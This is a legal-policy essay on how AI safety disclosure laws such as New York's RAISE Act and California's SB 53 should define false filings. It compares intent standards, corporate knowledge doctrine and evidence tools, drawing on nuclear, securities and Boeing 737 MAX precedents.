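Publishing more than one framework can have the same effect as ambiguous wording. In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to meet its legal obligations. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company promised to assess each new model for cyber offense, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and assign it a risk tier from one to three in each category. The Midas Project complained in September that OpenAI had published no tiers for GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had assessed both under its older Preparedness Framework, which the Midas Project says does not cover loss of control.

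OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. It called the Preparedness Framework the "foundation" of its approach and said the newer document explained how its practices align with regulatory requirements. This position is harder to defend than the one it took in February, because a promise to assign a tier from one to three leaves little room for interpretation. If OpenAI never assigned the tiers, it broke that promise. If it assigned them but did not publish them, it may have left required information out of its transparency reports, which must summarize the results of assessments under the framework.

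The September complaint was easier to make because OpenAI's promises had been specific. Companies may conclude that they should promise less. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, told Fortune that it was "totally up to them to choose what the rules are". A cautious lawyer could replace "we will assign a risk tier" with "we consider relevant risks as appropriate", a promise that would be almost impossible to break.

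Securities law gives companies a similar incentive to be vague. In *Singh v. Cigna* (2019), investors sued a health insurer that had described its compliance efforts in general terms before regulators found serious failures. A federal appeals court dismissed the case because reasonable investors would not have relied on such generic statements. A more detailed description would have exposed the company to a greater risk of liability.

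### Prescribing the questions

A regulator can reduce this problem by writing the questions itself and specifying the form of the answers. On Form U4, for example, stockbrokers answer yes-or-no questions that bear on their honesty and give details of each "yes". An AI regulator could write similar questions for the four common safety claims.

| What a developer might write | What the regulator could ask for instead |
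|---|---|
| "The model scored 22% on the test" | A table of every run, with the model version, tools, number of attempts and whether safeguards were on |
| "Misalignment risk is low" | The main evidence for this view, any written disagreement from staff, and a finding that would change the conclusion |
| "We followed our framework" | "Done", "not done" or "did not apply" for each commitment, with the reason and the name of the executive who checked |
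| "The model did not demonstrate this ability" | The best result in any test, the methods used to draw the ability out, and known methods that the testers did not try |

This form would have required OpenAI to write "did not apply" beside the disputed safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex and explain why. The regulator could then have asked about autonomy on the day of the release, instead of learning about the issue from a watchdog.

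New York's DIGIT could require some answers through its powers over the disclosure statement and further reporting. It is less clear that DIGIT could dictate a framework's layout, because the Act leaves each developer to describe its own methods. California has less flexibility because, as Gluck notes, SB 53 lacks New York's direct rulemaking authority. Gluck also notes that neither law explicitly requires any particular test, so a developer could answer some of these questions accurately by writing "we did not test this".

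That answer would still be useful, because the regulator would know about the gap and could ask the company to explain it. But a fixed list of questions becomes outdated as models change, and a company can comply with it while hiding a danger nobody thought to ask about. The regulator should therefore end the form by asking whether the developer knows of anything else that would make its answers misleading. A developer that answered "no" while hiding a failed test would have made a false statement of fact, which is easier to prove than an omission.

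The First Amendment may limit what a state can make companies publish. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required social media companies to report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech. The court thought the law probably compelled companies to express opinions on controversial subjects. Questions about test conditions and results are more factual. A regulator could further reduce the legal risk by collecting developers' opinions about risk in confidential filings and requiring them to publish only the facts.

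## How much intent a violation should require

A filing can be false even though everyone involved was honest and careful. A legislature has to decide whether such a filing breaks the law, or whether the regulator must also show that somebody was careless or dishonest. Lawyers call this the state-of-mind standard. This table lists five common standards, each harder for the regulator to prove than the one above it.

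| Standard | When a false filing is a violation | Rules that use it |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Always, whatever the filer knew and however careful it was | Atomic Energy Act, section 186; New York's disclosure statement |
| Negligence | The filer did not take reasonable care to get it right | FCC rule 1.17(a)(2); EU AI Act, Article 101 |
| Recklessness | The filer knew of a serious risk that it was false and went ahead | UK Financial Services and Markets Act, section 398 |
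| Knowledge | The filer knew it was false | 18 U.S.C. 1001 |
| Intent to deceive | The filer knew it was false and meant to mislead the regulator | FCC rule 1.17(a)(1) |

### Liability without fault

The NRC fined a Virginia utility $32,500 for seven false statements about the geology of its North Anna site, even though the parties agreed that the utility had believed the statements when it made them. The Fourth Circuit upheld the fine in *Virginia Electric and Power Company v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1978). Section 186 of the Atomic Energy Act refers to "any material false statement" and does not mention knowledge, and the court accepted the NRC's view that it needs accurate information to protect the public.

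The licensing board that first heard the case reasoned that the utility could defeat the safety purposes of the Act if it could avoid responsibility because its employees or contractors had not told it something important (Environmental Law Reporter's *VEPCO at Fault*, 2011). By the same reasoning, an AI developer would be responsible for a false claim that its test machines were offline, even if an outside evaluator such as Irregular had made the mistake.

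Strict liability had a limit even in this case. The NRC cleared the utility of 12 other charges, two of them about an opinion that a consultant sincerely held and had based on adequate investigation. A developer that carefully assessed a model's risk as low and turned out to be wrong could make the same defense.

The case also shows how much the standard matters. In 1977 the Justice Department recommended against prosecuting the utility under 18 U.S.C. 1001, which requires knowledge. The Fourth Circuit refused to consider the recommendation because it was irrelevant to the civil fine.

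In New York, a developer is also liable if it "submits false information" in its disclosure statement, whatever the reason. But the fine is $1,000 for each day that the developer "fails to correct false information", according to the text published by the New York State Senate, so it penalizes delay more than the original mistake. The state can impose the fine only after notice and a hearing.

The law does not specify when the daily penalty starts. If it starts on the day of filing, an honest error that nobody noticed for 200 days could cost the developer $200,000. DIGIT could avoid this by starting the penalty when the developer learns of the error.

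### Carelessness

The FCC used to prohibit only misrepresentations and willful omissions. In 2002 it proposed a broader rule, pointing out that incorrect information prevents it from doing its job, and it adopted one the next year (Federal Register, 2003). Rule 1.17(a)(1) prohibits intentional falsehoods, and Rule 1.17(a)(2) prohibits written statements that are incorrect or misleading if the filer had no "reasonable basis" for believing otherwise. The FCC explained that filers must use due diligence, including taking active steps to check what they submit.

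In CommLawBlog's *From the FCC Police Blotter* (2012), communications lawyers called the second part "misrepresentation lite" and warned clients that any inaccuracy could now get them into trouble unless they could show a reasonable basis for it. If the lawyers were right, filers in practice had to prove that they had been careful, although the rule does not put that burden on them.

The FCC limited the rule in ways that an AI regulator could copy. A spoken statement breaks it only if the speaker meant to deceive. The negligence clause also does not apply when companies comment on general policy, because the FCC did not want disputes about accuracy to discourage people from taking part. Similarly, the NRC does not normally penalize unsworn spoken mistakes unless they involve at least "careless disregard" or a company official made them while giving it significant information. An engineer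 at an AI company should be able to answer an inspector's question on the phone without first calling a lawyer.

Under Article 101 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can fine a provider of a general-purpose model that "intentionally or negligently" supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. EU merger law has the same wording, which the Commission applied to Facebook's 2014 purchase of WhatsApp. Facebook had told the Commission that it could not reliably match the two services' user accounts automatically. In 2017 the Commission found that this was already technically possible in 2014 and that Facebook staff had known it. Facebook said its errors were not intentional, but the Commission could fine the company without proving intent because negligence was enough.

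### Recklessness and the Staley case

Section 398 of Britain's Financial Services and Markets Act makes it a crime to give a financial regulator materially false or misleading information "knowingly or recklessly" when complying with the Act. A reckless filer sees a serious risk that a statement is false and files it without checking.

The case of Jes Staley, the former Barclays chief executive, shows how a tribunal can judge recklessness toward a regulator. The FCA relied on its own conduct rules rather than section 398. Those rules require senior managers to act with integrity, be open and cooperative with regulators, and disclose what a regulator would reasonably expect to hear about. *Landmark decision on integrity in financial services cases* (2025), published by Fountain Court, the barristers' chambers that acted for the FCA, lists breaches of all three requirements.

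Barclays claimed in a letter to the FCA that Staley did not have a close relationship with Jeffrey Epstein and that their last contact had been "well before" he joined the bank (4 Stone Buildings' *Staley v FCA*, 2025). But Staley had called Epstein one of his "deepest" and "most cherished" friends in emails (FCA's *Upper Tribunal upholds Jes Staley ban*, 2025). He had also been in touch with Epstein days before Barclays announced his appointment.

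The Upper Tribunal found that Staley knew both statements were inaccurate when he approved the letter, and that he had recklessly misled the FCA. The first finding concerns his knowledge of the facts, and the second concerns his attitude to the risk of misleading the regulator. They are therefore consistent, even though knowing that a statement is false goes beyond recklessness about whether it is true. An AI law that uses a word such as "recklessly" should specify whether it refers to the person's knowledge of the facts or to their attitude to the risk of misleading the regulator.

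The tribunal decided that Staley was reckless by looking at his motives and expectations. He had a reason to play down the friendship and did not expect the full extent of the emails to come to light, according to MPA's *Staley also fined £1.1 million over misleading statements* (2025). If an AI executive approved a reassuring test report, a regulator could similarly ask what the executive stood to gain and whether anybody outside the company had the logs.

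The official summary of the Upper Tribunal's *James Edward Staley v The Financial Conduct Authority* (2025) describes Staley's fault as failing to correct inaccurate statements in a letter his employer sent. He did not write the letter himself. The case is a useful precedent for AI companies, where a chief executive may approve a filing that other people drafted.

The British courts have disagreed about how to test for recklessness. In a case about Markos Markou, who ran a mortgage broker, the Court of Appeal overturned the Upper Tribunal's decision and set out the test for senior managers (Addleshaw Goddard, 2025). Markou appealed to the UK Supreme Court, arguing in *Financial Conduct Authority (Respondent) v Markou (Appellant)* (2025) that the Court of Appeal had used the wrong tests for both recklessness and dishonesty. An AI statute could avoid some of this litigation by defining recklessness.

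### Knowledge, willfulness and intent

The main American criminal law on lying to the government, 18 U.S.C. 1001, applies to anyone who "knowingly and willfully" makes a materially false statement. It covers matters within the federal government's jurisdiction, so it could apply to filings under the proposed FRONTIER Act but not normally to filings in New York or California.

"Willfully" means different things in different laws. In some it means only that a person acted on purpose. Since 2014 the Justice Department has accepted that under section 1001 it means the person knew the conduct was unlawful.

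The Robare Group, a Texas investment adviser, received payments from the brokerage firm Fidelity when its clients invested in certain funds. Its filings did not properly disclose this arrangement. The SEC found that the firm and its two owners had been negligent. On the same facts, it also found that they had broken section 207 of the Investment Advisers Act, which makes it unlawful "willfully to omit" a required material fact (quoted in Counsel Stack's *Material misstatements*).

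In *Robare Group v. SEC* (2019), the D.C. Circuit upheld the SEC's finding of negligence but threw out its finding of willful omission. The court held that a person who willfully omits something must at least intend to leave it out, and the SEC had shown only carelessness. A regulator that must prove willfulness therefore cannot do so by listing the checks a company failed to make.

The FCC's rule 1.17(a)(1) sets the highest standard of the five. The rule uses the word "intentionally", but the FCC said it would keep its traditional definition of misrepresentation and lack of candor, which requires actual intent to deceive the agency.

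### New York's change of standard

New York changed its intent standard for safety statements within a few months. The version of the RAISE Act that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 barred large developers from "knowingly" making false or materially misleading statements or omissions in their safety documents. In January, National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) still told companies to expect that standard.

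The version Hochul signed on March 27, 2026, leaves out "knowingly" and prohibits any materially false or misleading statement on the subjects it covers. A separate paragraph exempts any statement that was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances".

The new wording seems to have come from California's SB 53, which has the same exception. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Hochul had objected that the December bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", and the amendments addressed this by following California's law. Developers became liable for more kinds of mistakes, but the legislature also cut the maximum fines to a tenth of the earlier figures.

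The exception applies only if the developer sincerely believed its statement and had good reason to believe it. An executive who believed a test result without good reason would not qualify, nor would one who repeated a plausible result while privately thinking it was wrong. Together the conditions amount to a negligence standard plus a requirement of honesty.

Under the December text, the Attorney General would have needed evidence, such as an email or a witness, that somebody at the company had known the statement was false. Under the March text, the case would be more about who checked the result, how recently, and what a check would have found. Keeping the filing team away from bad news could have protected a developer under the December text, but would expose it to liability under the March text.

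The Act does not say who must prove good faith and reasonableness. American courts usually put the burden on whoever relies on an exception that the legislature put in a separate provision. In *Meacham v. Knolls Atomic Power Laboratory* (2008), the US Supreme Court made an employer prove such an exemption from age-discrimination law. A New York court could do the same. The Attorney General would then have to prove that the statement was materially false or misleading, and the developer would have to prove that it had been honest and careful. This would be sensible, because the developer has the test logs and knows who read them.

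A developer would reply, first, that under the paragraph the prohibition "shall not apply" to reasonable statements made in good faith, so the state must show that it does apply. Second, the developer would argue that the Act regulates speech. In *Illinois ex rel. Madigan v. Telemarketing Associates* (2003), the US Supreme Court let a state sue fundraisers for deceiving donors, but noted that the state had to prove by clear and convincing evidence that the fundraisers knowingly made false statements and intended to mislead donors.

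The free-speech argument is stronger for public statements than for filings, and the March text covers both. The December version applied only to statements in or about the documents the law required. The current version would also cover an interview or a post on X about catastrophic risk. "Reasonable under the circumstances" presumably requires less checking before an interview than before a formal report, but the legislature could have removed the doubt by following the FCC and penalizing spoken remarks only if intentionally false.

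The exception also has two limits that developers might overlook. First, it protects only statements. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI said it had read its own framework correctly. If a court found that reading wrong but reasonable, California's exception could protect the company's statement that it had complied, but it would not excuse a failure to follow the framework, which is a separate violation in both states. Second, New York's exception does not apply to the disclosure statement, so a developer could have a defense for an honest mistake about a weapons test but not for one about an owner.

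The Act's rule on catastrophic-risk statements also binds smaller developers, but a laboratory with revenue below $500 million faces no fine under the Act for breaking it. The penalty section in the text from the New York State Legislature covers only large developers, and it applies to them if they break either part of the rule. Davis Polk's (2026) statement that the Act has no means of enforcing the rule against frontier developers therefore seems too broad.

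### An example: 12 or 31

Suppose a regulator requires a developer to report the highest score its model has reached on a 100-question test of weapons-related biology. The model scored 12 on the first run and 31 on a second run, a week before the filing was due. Under the developer's framework, any score above 25 calls for stronger safeguards, so the difference is material. The developer reported 12 in its filing. The table shows whether that is a violation under each standard, depending on how it happened.

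| What happened | Strict liability | Negligence | Recklessness | Knowledge | Intent to deceive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typing error: a clerk copied the wrong line, and a colleague who checked the form missed it | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Unchecked rerun: the filing team never asked whether anyone had repeated the test | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Ignored warning: an engineer wrote that the 12 might be out of date, and the head of filings sent it without looking | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
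| Known falsehood: the head of filings had seen the 31 but sent the old draft to meet a deadline, planning to fix it the next week | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Lie to win approval: the chief executive told staff to report 12 so that the regulator would allow the release | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

New York's December text would have covered only the last two cases. The March text covers all but the typing error, and even for that error the developer might have to prove that the colleague's check was reasonable. If nobody had checked the form, the typing error would probably be negligent too.

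The last two columns are harder to separate than they look. The head of filings who planned to fix the number later did not intend to deceive anyone, but she knew that the regulator would rely on a false figure in the meantime. The FCC can infer an intent to deceive from proof that a filer knew a statement was false, so it might well find that she had one.

The unchecked rerun raises the same issue as *Robare*. The filing team left out the 31, but it could not have done so intentionally, because it had never heard of that result. It is harder to say whether the evaluation team's knowledge of the result counts as the company's, because that depends on how the law combines what different employees know.

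Companies would more often argue about a result they had seen and rejected. The developer might say that it left out the 31 because the answers had leaked to the model. That could be a good reason, but the company's defense would be much stronger if it had investigated the leak before filing and told the regulator about both scores. Calling the 31 a fluke would be less convincing, because if the two runs used different questions of equal difficulty, chance alone would produce a gap that large only about once in a thousand times.

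The result also changes if the second run took place after the filing, because the filing was accurate when the developer made it. No standard would make it a violation. Under its enforcement policy, the NRC treats information overtaken by new discoveries the same way, provided that the company corrects it when the new information becomes available. If a filing was wrong from the start, the NRC may treat the error more severely once the company realizes this and says nothing, so an innocent mistake can become a knowing one.

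### Why the nuclear regulator dropped its single label

After the North Anna case, the NRC used the term "material false statement" for both innocent errors and deliberate lies. It changed its approach in 1987 because most people took the term to mean lying, and it worried that some would withhold information for fear of the label. These reasons appear in a memo and draft rule from the agency's secretary, Samuel Chilk (1987), *Staff Requirements*.

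Most comments supported the change. A few opposed it, arguing that the threat of an embarrassing label gave companies a stronger reason to report fully and on time. The NRC replied that it would get more accurate information by saving the label for the worst cases. It offered no figures for either view, and the question is hard to settle because nobody can count the facts companies decided not to volunteer.

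The NRC still required companies to give it complete and accurate information, whether or not they knew of any errors. But it could now order corrections or impose fines without accusing anyone of making a "material false statement". The Justice Department welcomed the change because the old term was easy to confuse with the crime in section 1001.

The agency then graded violations by state of mind and by importance. If a company official showed careless disregard for the truth, the violation fell into the second-highest of four main levels. Commissioner Kenneth Carr defined careless disregard as a reckless or callously indifferent attitude to one's responsibilities. An innocent error could reach the same level if the correct information would probably have led the NRC to act, such as by ordering the company to explain why it should keep its license. Errors caused by officials' inadequate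 work normally ranked one level lower.

Under that system, the typing error in the example could rank as high as the ignored warning, because a score of 31 would have changed the regulator's decision. That ranking makes sense for deciding how urgently the company must correct the filing, but less sense for deciding whom to punish, because the clerk's mistake is no more blameworthy when the number is important.

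The NRC dealt with individuals in a separate rule, the Deliberate Misconduct Rule of 1991, which applies to employees and contractors who knowingly give false information or deliberately cause a violation. A company can therefore break the accuracy rule without anyone on its staff breaking the misconduct rule. The 1987 rule left a gap for contractors because it did not mention outside suppliers that submit information to the NRC. NRC's *Requirement To Submit Complete and Accurate Information* describes a later petition asking the agency to hold these suppliers to the same duty of accuracy. An AI law that covers developers but not their evaluators would have the same gap.

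### Matching the standard to the consequence

An AI regulator could require more proof of fault as the consequences become more severe, rather than apply one standard to everything.

| Consequence | Minimum state of mind | Who faces it | Cases in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting the filing, with a daily charge for delay after the developer learns of the error | None | Company | All five |
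| A fine | Negligence | Company | The unchecked rerun and everything worse |
| A ban from responsible posts | Recklessness | The people who made or approved the decision | The ignored warning and everything worse |
| Prosecution | Recklessness, with prison only for knowing falsehoods | The same people and the company | The ignored warning and everything worse |

A company should have to correct an inaccurate filing whether or not it was at fault, because the regulator needs the right number. If a company reported a score of 12 and the true score was 31, the model needs stronger safeguards, and a month of argument over who was to blame would delay them. A company also has less reason to resist a correction if making one is not an admission of wrongdoing.

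Economists have an argument for applying strict liability to fines as well. A company fined for every error will look for the cheapest way to prevent errors, and no court has to decide how much checking was enough, which is attractive in a field with few agreed standards of care. But a company can also reduce its errors by disclosing less in its filings.

Suppose a safety report contains 400 factual statements, each with a 0.5% chance of being wrong despite reasonable care. The chance of at least one error is then about 87%. If the company cut the report to 40 statements, the chance would fall to 18%. Companies already have an incentive to make vague promises, and fines for innocent mistakes would also encourage them to write short, uninformative reports. A negligence standard avoids most of this, because a careful company can write a long report without expecting a fine.

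Negligence has its own weakness because somebody has to define reasonable care. Judges and regulators who know that the 31 was later found may also overestimate how easy it would have been to find beforehand. The regulator can reduce both problems by listing the basic checks in advance. For a test score, it could require the developer to search its records for later runs, have the head of evaluation confirm the figure, and record any result it left out and why. New York's DIGIT can make rules under the Act and could try to define "reasonable under the circumstances" this way, although a court might not defer to its definition.

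The main argument for requiring recklessness before a ban is that if an honest mistake could end a career, careful people would be even less willing to become head of evaluation. Those who took the job might fill every report with so many qualifications that nobody could use it. British regulators already separate the company's fault from the individual's in some cases. Metro Bank published incorrect figures about its risk-weighted assets in 2018, when the listing rules required it to take reasonable care over such announcements. In the Upper Tribunal's *Craig Francis Donaldson and David Thomas Arden v The Financial Conduct Authority* (2025), the judge considered separately whether the bank had broken the rules and whether its two former executives had been "knowingly concerned" in the breach, and she reduced the executives' penalties.

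But a ban based on recklessness can fall on the wrong person. In the ignored-warning case, the engineer's message went to the head of filings, who may have been rushing to meet a deadline the chief executive had set. The chief executive never saw the warning. A law should therefore cover anyone who approves a false filing or pressures others into sending it, as well as the person who signs it. Staley's case shows that a regulator can hold an executive responsible for a letter he only approved, but Staley knew the facts, and it is harder to do this when an executive makes sure that nobody tells him anything.

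Prosecutors and legislators disagree about how much intent a crime should require. Section 398 covers recklessness but allows only a fine, while Section 1001 requires knowledge and allows up to five years in prison. The proposed design combines the two by allowing a criminal fine for recklessness and prison only for a knowing falsehood. Adding many more levels of intent would probably do little good. The American law on certifying company accounts sets separate maximum sentences for executives who certify a false report "knowing" that it is wrong and for those who do so "willfully", and lawyers have struggled to explain the difference.

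A more basic objection is that intent is the wrong thing to measure. A model whose true score was 31 would be just as dangerous whether the developer had lied about the score or failed to check it. A careless developer might even be the greater threat, since a liar at least knows that the model needs watching. This is a good reason to let the regulator restrict a model or order tests without proving fault, but a weaker reason to punish innocent people more harshly.

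The objection has more force for a company's license. The D.C. Circuit held in *Contemporary Media* that revocation is not a punishment. If so, a regulator should be able to suspend a developer that keeps filing wrong numbers, even if each mistake is innocent, because the pattern shows that the company is not competent. The tiers in the table would then apply to fines, bans and prosecutions, and the fitness test would apply to the license. The NRC keeps a similar power for serious cases in which a failure to correct information raises doubts about a company's "fundamental trustworthiness".

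Tiers could also weaken a test of character. If negligence is enough for a fine, the regulator has little reason to spend years proving that someone lied. It could accept a payment for carelessness and close the case, and the company could truthfully tell the next regulator that nobody had found it dishonest. An AI law could therefore require every settlement over a false filing to state what the regulator concluded about the filer's state of mind, or that it reached no conclusion. A later licensing agency would then know whether it still had to investigate.

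## Proving what a company knew

To ban an executive for recklessness or prosecute a company for lying, the government must prove what somebody knew when the company filed. This is harder with a company than with a person, because the facts may be spread among employees who never spoke to each other. In the earlier example of the unchecked rerun, the evaluation team had seen the score of 31, but the filing team had not and reported 12. Whether the company knew that its filing was false depends on whose knowledge the law counts.

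### Whose knowledge counts

American federal criminal law usually treats any employee's knowledge as the company's. *The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm* traces this rule to a 1909 Supreme Court decision against a railroad. A company is guilty if one employee, however junior, commits the crime on the job, with the state of mind the crime requires, and at least partly for the company's benefit.

British law traditionally treated a company as knowing only what the people at the top knew. In *Tesco v Nattrass* (1972), a supermarket chain escaped conviction over a misleading price because the store manager at fault was too junior to be part of the company's "directing mind and will". This made large companies harder to convict than small ones, whose owners tend to know what their staff are doing. In 2023 Parliament made companies liable for economic crimes committed by a wider group of senior managers.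 But any rule limited to managers gives a company a reason to keep bad news away from them.

Neither approach works well when knowledge is divided among employees. *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics* (Nyquist, Bronstein and Woldemichael, 2026) gives the example of an employee who certifies to the government that his company has no conflict of interest with a contractor. A colleague knows of a conflict but not of the certificate, so the company has made a false statement even though neither employee has lied.

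Some courts have dealt with this by adding up what employees knew. The leading case is the First Circuit's *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A.* (1987). Banks had to report cash withdrawals above $10,000. On 31 occasions, a customer withdrew more than that by handing a teller several smaller checks at once, and the bank reported none of these withdrawals until it received a grand jury subpoena. The trial judge told the jury that if three employees each knew one part of the reporting rule, "the bank knows them all".

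The bank objected that this would let a jury convict it merely for having poor internal communications. The appeal court answered that large companies divide knowledge among their staff and cannot plead innocence because nobody put the pieces together. But the court did not have to rely on added-up knowledge alone. A former teller had testified that a head teller knew the withdrawals were reportable and once chose not to report one because the man was "a good customer". (The jury acquitted that head teller of helping the bank break the law.)

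Critics accept that a company can possess facts that no single employee has put together, but deny that this shows an intent to lie. In a 2010 case about a government contractor, the D.C. Circuit refused to let a plaintiff prove guilty knowledge by combining "scraps of 'innocent' knowledge" from people who had no contact with each other. When prosecutors charged the utility PG&E with willful breaches of pipeline safety law, they told the grand jury it could consider the actions of all the company's employees. At trial, though, the judge told jurors they could find that the company had acted willfully only if a particular employee had.

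The Justice Department now seems to agree with the critics. According to Nyquist and colleagues, senior officials said in December 2025 that prosecutors should generally pursue a company only when they also have enough evidence to charge an individual. That policy would make it difficult to bring a criminal case against an AI developer whose evaluation and filing teams rarely talked.

But a company can't safely divide up knowledge on purpose. Under *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), the Supreme Court treats people as knowing a fact if they believed it was probably true and took deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. The judge in the Bank of New England case also let the jury convict if the bank had shown "flagrant organizational indifference" to its duties. Jurors could consider whether it had trained its staff and checked their compliance. The indifference test suits AI filings better than adding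 up employees' knowledge, because it penalizes a company for how it ran its reporting system rather than for an intention that nobody had.

Employees' combined knowledge also matters less where negligence is enough for a fine, as it is under New York's Act. But the Act doesn't specify whose good faith counts if one team was honest and another was not.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing admitted that its employees had deceived its regulator, the FAA, but prosecutors could not convict the one employee they charged. The 737 MAX had new flight-control software, MCAS, that could push the plane's nose down. Boeing first designed it to work at high speed and in 2016 extended it to low speed. Mark Forkner, the plane's chief technical pilot, dealt with the FAA group that decided how much training pilots needed. He asked the group to leave MCAS out of the training, and the group's 2017 report did not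 mention the software. MCAS contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people.

In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States, alleging that two employees had intentionally misled the FAA. Boeing accepted responsibility and agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion under a deferred prosecution agreement. Only $243.6 million was a criminal penalty, Courthouse News reported, and most of the rest was compensation for airlines. According to PubKGroup, the department did not require an independent monitor because it attributed the deception to specific individuals and did not consider it pervasive.

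A grand jury indicted Forkner later that year. The judge dismissed two counts about false statements on aircraft parts because software was not a "part" under that statute, according to his lawyers' slides, Gerger Hennessy Martin's *The Boeing 737MAX Criminal Trial* (2022). That left four counts of wire fraud. Prosecutors had to prove that Forkner had learned of the change to MCAS and deliberately hidden it as part of a scheme to get money from the airlines buying the plane.

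Their best-known evidence was a message he sent to a colleague in November 2016, after the software behaved strangely in a flight simulator: "So I basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". If he hadn't known about the change when he made his earlier statements, as "unknowingly" suggested, those statements were honest mistakes. Prosecutors therefore had to prove that he learned the truth afterwards and failed to correct them.

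*Why Boeing Pilot Forkner was Acquitted in the 737 Max Prosecution*, a trial report in AviationPros, explains why prosecutors could not convict him. A Boeing test pilot testified that the simulator had malfunctioned and that MCAS could not have activated in the conditions it was simulating. A senior engineer testified that Forkner had phoned him after the simulator incident and that the engineer had confirmed the change to MCAS, but nobody had made a record of the call. The defense could show that Boeing's engineers had kept sending Forkner's team a document that left out the change.

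The jury acquitted him in less than two hours. Godlewski reported in *Former Boeing Tech Pilot Found Not Guilty in 737 Max Case* that one juror called what happened a "corporate and regulatory failure of communication". The defense also maintained that others at the FAA knew of the change, so knowledge of it may have been divided among people at the regulator too.

Although Forkner was acquitted, others at Boeing knew about the change to MCAS, because its engineers had made it. In Senate testimony, Jacobsen (2024), a former FAA engineer, quoted minutes of a 2013 Boeing meeting that recorded a warning that emphasizing MCAS as a new function might have "a greater certification and training impact". The minutes are good evidence that the company had a motive to play the software down, but they cannot show what Forkner knew about the change he allegedly hid, because they were written three years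 before it.

The case against the company lasted four years longer. In May 2024 the department found that Boeing had broken the 2021 agreement by failing to set up an adequate program to prevent fraud. Boeing agreed to plead guilty that July, but the judge rejected the deal in December, according to the Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company*. In May 2025 the two sides signed a new agreement without a guilty plea. Fortune (2025) reported that Boeing would pay or invest another $1.1 billion and could choose its own compliance consultant. The department argued that a trial might end with no further punishment.

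The judge dismissed the charge in November 2025, although he thought the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability" (quoted in Insurance Journal, 2026). The victims' families failed to overturn the dismissal in the Fifth Circuit's *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026), and the court refused to rehear the case that May. No jury heard the evidence against Boeing itself. Boeing's 2021 admission was a term of a settlement, so it could not replace proof of what Forkner knew.

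### Creating the evidence in advance

A dated note of one phone call might have decided the Forkner case. An AI law can require companies to create such records before anyone suspects a problem. Proving a knowing falsehood takes more than one tool, because the government needs evidence that the company had the true information, that a particular person learned it in time, and that this person knew what the filing said.

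| Tool | What it helps to prove | How a company could evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Signed certification | The signer knew what the filing said and was responsible for checking it | Choose a signer who hears little bad news |
| File of tests behind each statement | The company had the true result on a certain date | Run unofficial tests and leave them out |
| Retention of unredacted documents | The company knew a fact that it removed from the public version | Discuss the fact only in calls or disappearing messages |
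| Whistleblower protection | A particular person received a warning | Let few employees see the whole picture, or pay departing staff to keep quiet |
| Comparison of filings | The company had the information when it wrote to another regulator | Send every regulator the same vague text |

**Certification.** The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, requires the chief executive and finance chief of a listed company to sign its quarterly and annual reports. They must certify that they have read the report, that as far as they know it is not misleading, and that they have set up procedures to bring important information to their attention. The last certification is especially useful because an executive who claims that nobody told him about a serious problem must then explain why the procedures failed.

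A signature doesn't prove that the signer knew a report was false. Richard Scrushy, who ran the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive tried under the certification law. All five of the company's former finance chiefs pleaded guilty to taking part in its accounting fraud and testified against him. He said they had deceived him, and a jury acquitted him in 2005. Four years later, in a civil case with a lower standard of proof, a judge held him responsible for the fraud and ordered him to pay about $2.9 billion.

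Now that Anthropic is listed, its executives will have to sign these certificates, which will cover what its annual reports disclose about AI risk. New York's AI law has no equivalent for safety filings, so no executive has to vouch for a transparency report. The cybersecurity rules of the state's Department of Financial Services are a suitable model. Each year, a financial company's highest-ranking executive and its security chief must either certify that the company materially complied or acknowledge in writing where it did not. The second option lets an executive report a problem without signing something false.

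A developer could keep a file that links every important statement in a filing to the test results behind it. The file should record who received each result and when, because the existence of a result doesn't show who read it. Such records can also protect innocent people, as Boeing's outdated engineering document protected Forkner.

Inspectors from the Food and Drug Administration have repeatedly caught drug factories running an unofficial "trial" test on a sample, then recording only a later test that gave a better result. An AI developer could do the same by calling its first evaluation runs practice. The evaluation software should therefore log every run automatically, with the time and model version, and staff should not be able to delete the entries.

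New York requires a developer that redacts a published document to keep the removed information for five years. An investigator could use the original to show that a company knew about a weakness and hid it by claiming it was a trade secret. But the clause covers only what the developer removed, not drafts, internal messages or test logs. Five years may also be too short, since Forkner's message was more than five years old when his trial began. A developer may have to keep evidence longer once it expects a lawsuit, but the state might not open an investigation until the five years are over.

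Automatic deletion is another problem. In 2023 a federal judge found that Google had failed to preserve employees' chats during an antitrust case, after letting employees decide which ones to save. An AI law could require developers to keep all messages about a safety filing, including executives' messages, from the first draft onward. The law could also require staff to note any call that changes a test result or a conclusion, since nobody can make a company record every conversation.

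**Whistleblowers.** An employee who warned a manager can supply the evidence that was missing in the Forkner case, especially if the warning was in writing. California's SB 53 protects staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. Large developers must also have an anonymous reporting channel and tell their officers and directors about the reports at least once a quarter. Those briefings make it much harder for directors to claim they knew nothing.

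SB 53's special protection does not cover an engineer outside safety work who sees a false figure. New York's AI law has no whistleblower clause, so employees there depend on the state's general employment law. Companies can also discourage former staff from speaking. Until a public outcry in May 2024, OpenAI threatened in its exit agreements to take away vested equity from departing employees who refused to promise not to criticize the company. A law should make such terms unenforceable against anyone who talks to a regulator.

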